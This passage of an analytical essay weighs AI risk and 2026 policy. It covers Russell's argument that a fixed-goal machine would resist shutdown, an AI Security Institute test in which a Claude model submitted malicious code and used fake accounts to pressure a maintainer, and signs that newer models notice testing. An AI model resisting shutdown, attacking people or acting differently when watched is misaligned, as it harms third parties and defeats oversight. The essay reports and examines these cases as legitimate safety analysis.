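A bomb can go off by accident, but unlike many AI systems, it doesn't work towards a goal. The designers of an AI system may fail to specify its goal completely. Russell argues that a highly capable machine with a fixed goal would resist being switched off, even without emotions or a wish to survive, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

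His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), and switching off is worth 0. If the user can stop the action whenever it would be harmful, the average rises to 8 (0.8 × 10). A machine designed to serve the user therefore does better by letting the user decide. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting. The calculation assumes that the user judges correctly, which may be doubtful when the machine has far more information than the user.

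There is already evidence of AI acting against its users' wishes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. But when they replayed the scenario and told it the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not fully carry over to ordinary use.

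Nielsen thinks the debate concentrates too much on whether AI will obey. A dictator or a doomsday cult could do enormous damage with a perfectly obedient system. He would ask how much power a system gives its user or itself. Russell's remedy might prevent a machine from escaping control, but a malicious user could still use the machine to do harm.

AI can also help develop remedies for its own harms, which the earlier technologies could not. Engineers did turn 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations, but nuclear weapons can't help anyone design protection against them. AI can search a program for flaws so that its owner can fix them, screen orders for dangerous DNA, and help researchers detect deception in other AI systems. This is the best support yet for Bacon's hope that the mechanical arts undo their own harm. However, attackers can search for the same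 flaws, and a criminal can exploit one faster than a hospital can install the fix. People also have to check the remedies an AI system proposes, which is difficult if they don't trust the system or can't follow its reasoning.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence are exaggerated. They expect AI to change the world slowly, as earlier general technologies did, while organisations learn to use it and people keep control through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They consider nuclear power a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. Accidents at power stations did their worst damage nearby and provoked a powerful backlash. According to Russell, the world added nuclear capacity from 1991 to 2010 at only about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. An AI company that knows this history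 has a strong commercial reason to be careful, although the nuclear industry had the same reason before 1986.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model. An AI system that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rather improve email filters and train staff. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and to reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. They admit that the two policies conflict. Making powerful models widely available helps defenders and prevents a few companies from dominating, but it would be reckless if such a model could escape control.

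The choice between resilience and nonproliferation depends largely on how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. "AI as Normal Technology" calls this a speculative risk, because more research might show that the true danger is zero. It compares the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth until further measurements ruled it out. The example supports caution at least as well, because astronomers treated 2 per cent as a good reason to keep measuring, and they would have needed years to deflect the asteroid if it had been on course to hit.

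Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that any system without common sense would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The British test counts against this argument, because the model could usually identify the attack as harmful but carried it out anyway.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Recent evidence also casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between the ten best AI forecasters and ten professionals, who had been far ahead in early 2025.

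In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to reorganise before they use a new tool. They want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do. This would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, and it needs no agreement with China. But it requires money and the cooperation of thousands of organisations, and they doubt that the American government is currently good at arranging either.

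### The political measures of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, most resembles the Paris Agreement because its commitments are voluntary. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

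Outside auditors could see more than the public can, which would partly make up for the secrecy around unreleased models. But AI companies choose and pay the auditors, and a company that fails an audit may face only embarrassment. The small number of companies is an advantage, as it was when governments dealt with the makers of CFCs.

The talks between the United States and China are more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made a misunderstanding less likely but did not limit any weapons. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the two governments planned regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine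 Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

Talks like these can help if each government is willing to be careful once it believes the other is. But neither can verify that the other is being careful, because neither has offered inspections. If both governments think superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, they would need something much closer to the nuclear controls that failed to win agreement in 1946.

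Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Banning precursors follows the reasoning of the 1946 plan to control nuclear plants. But a uranium plant has few uses, while the traits that lead towards superintelligence may also make AI useful. Reason's article on the bill (November 2026) objects that it would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would not affect most products, but it would be hard to define because AI already writes much of its developers' code.

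An American ban would not bind China. Supporters of the ban could reply that the United States has most of the leading companies, so a pause there would slow the whole field and might make a treaty easier to negotiate. Von Neumann's objection still applies, since a country that ignored the ban might gain a military advantage. The bill is also unlikely to become law soon, because Trump would have to sign it even after the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".
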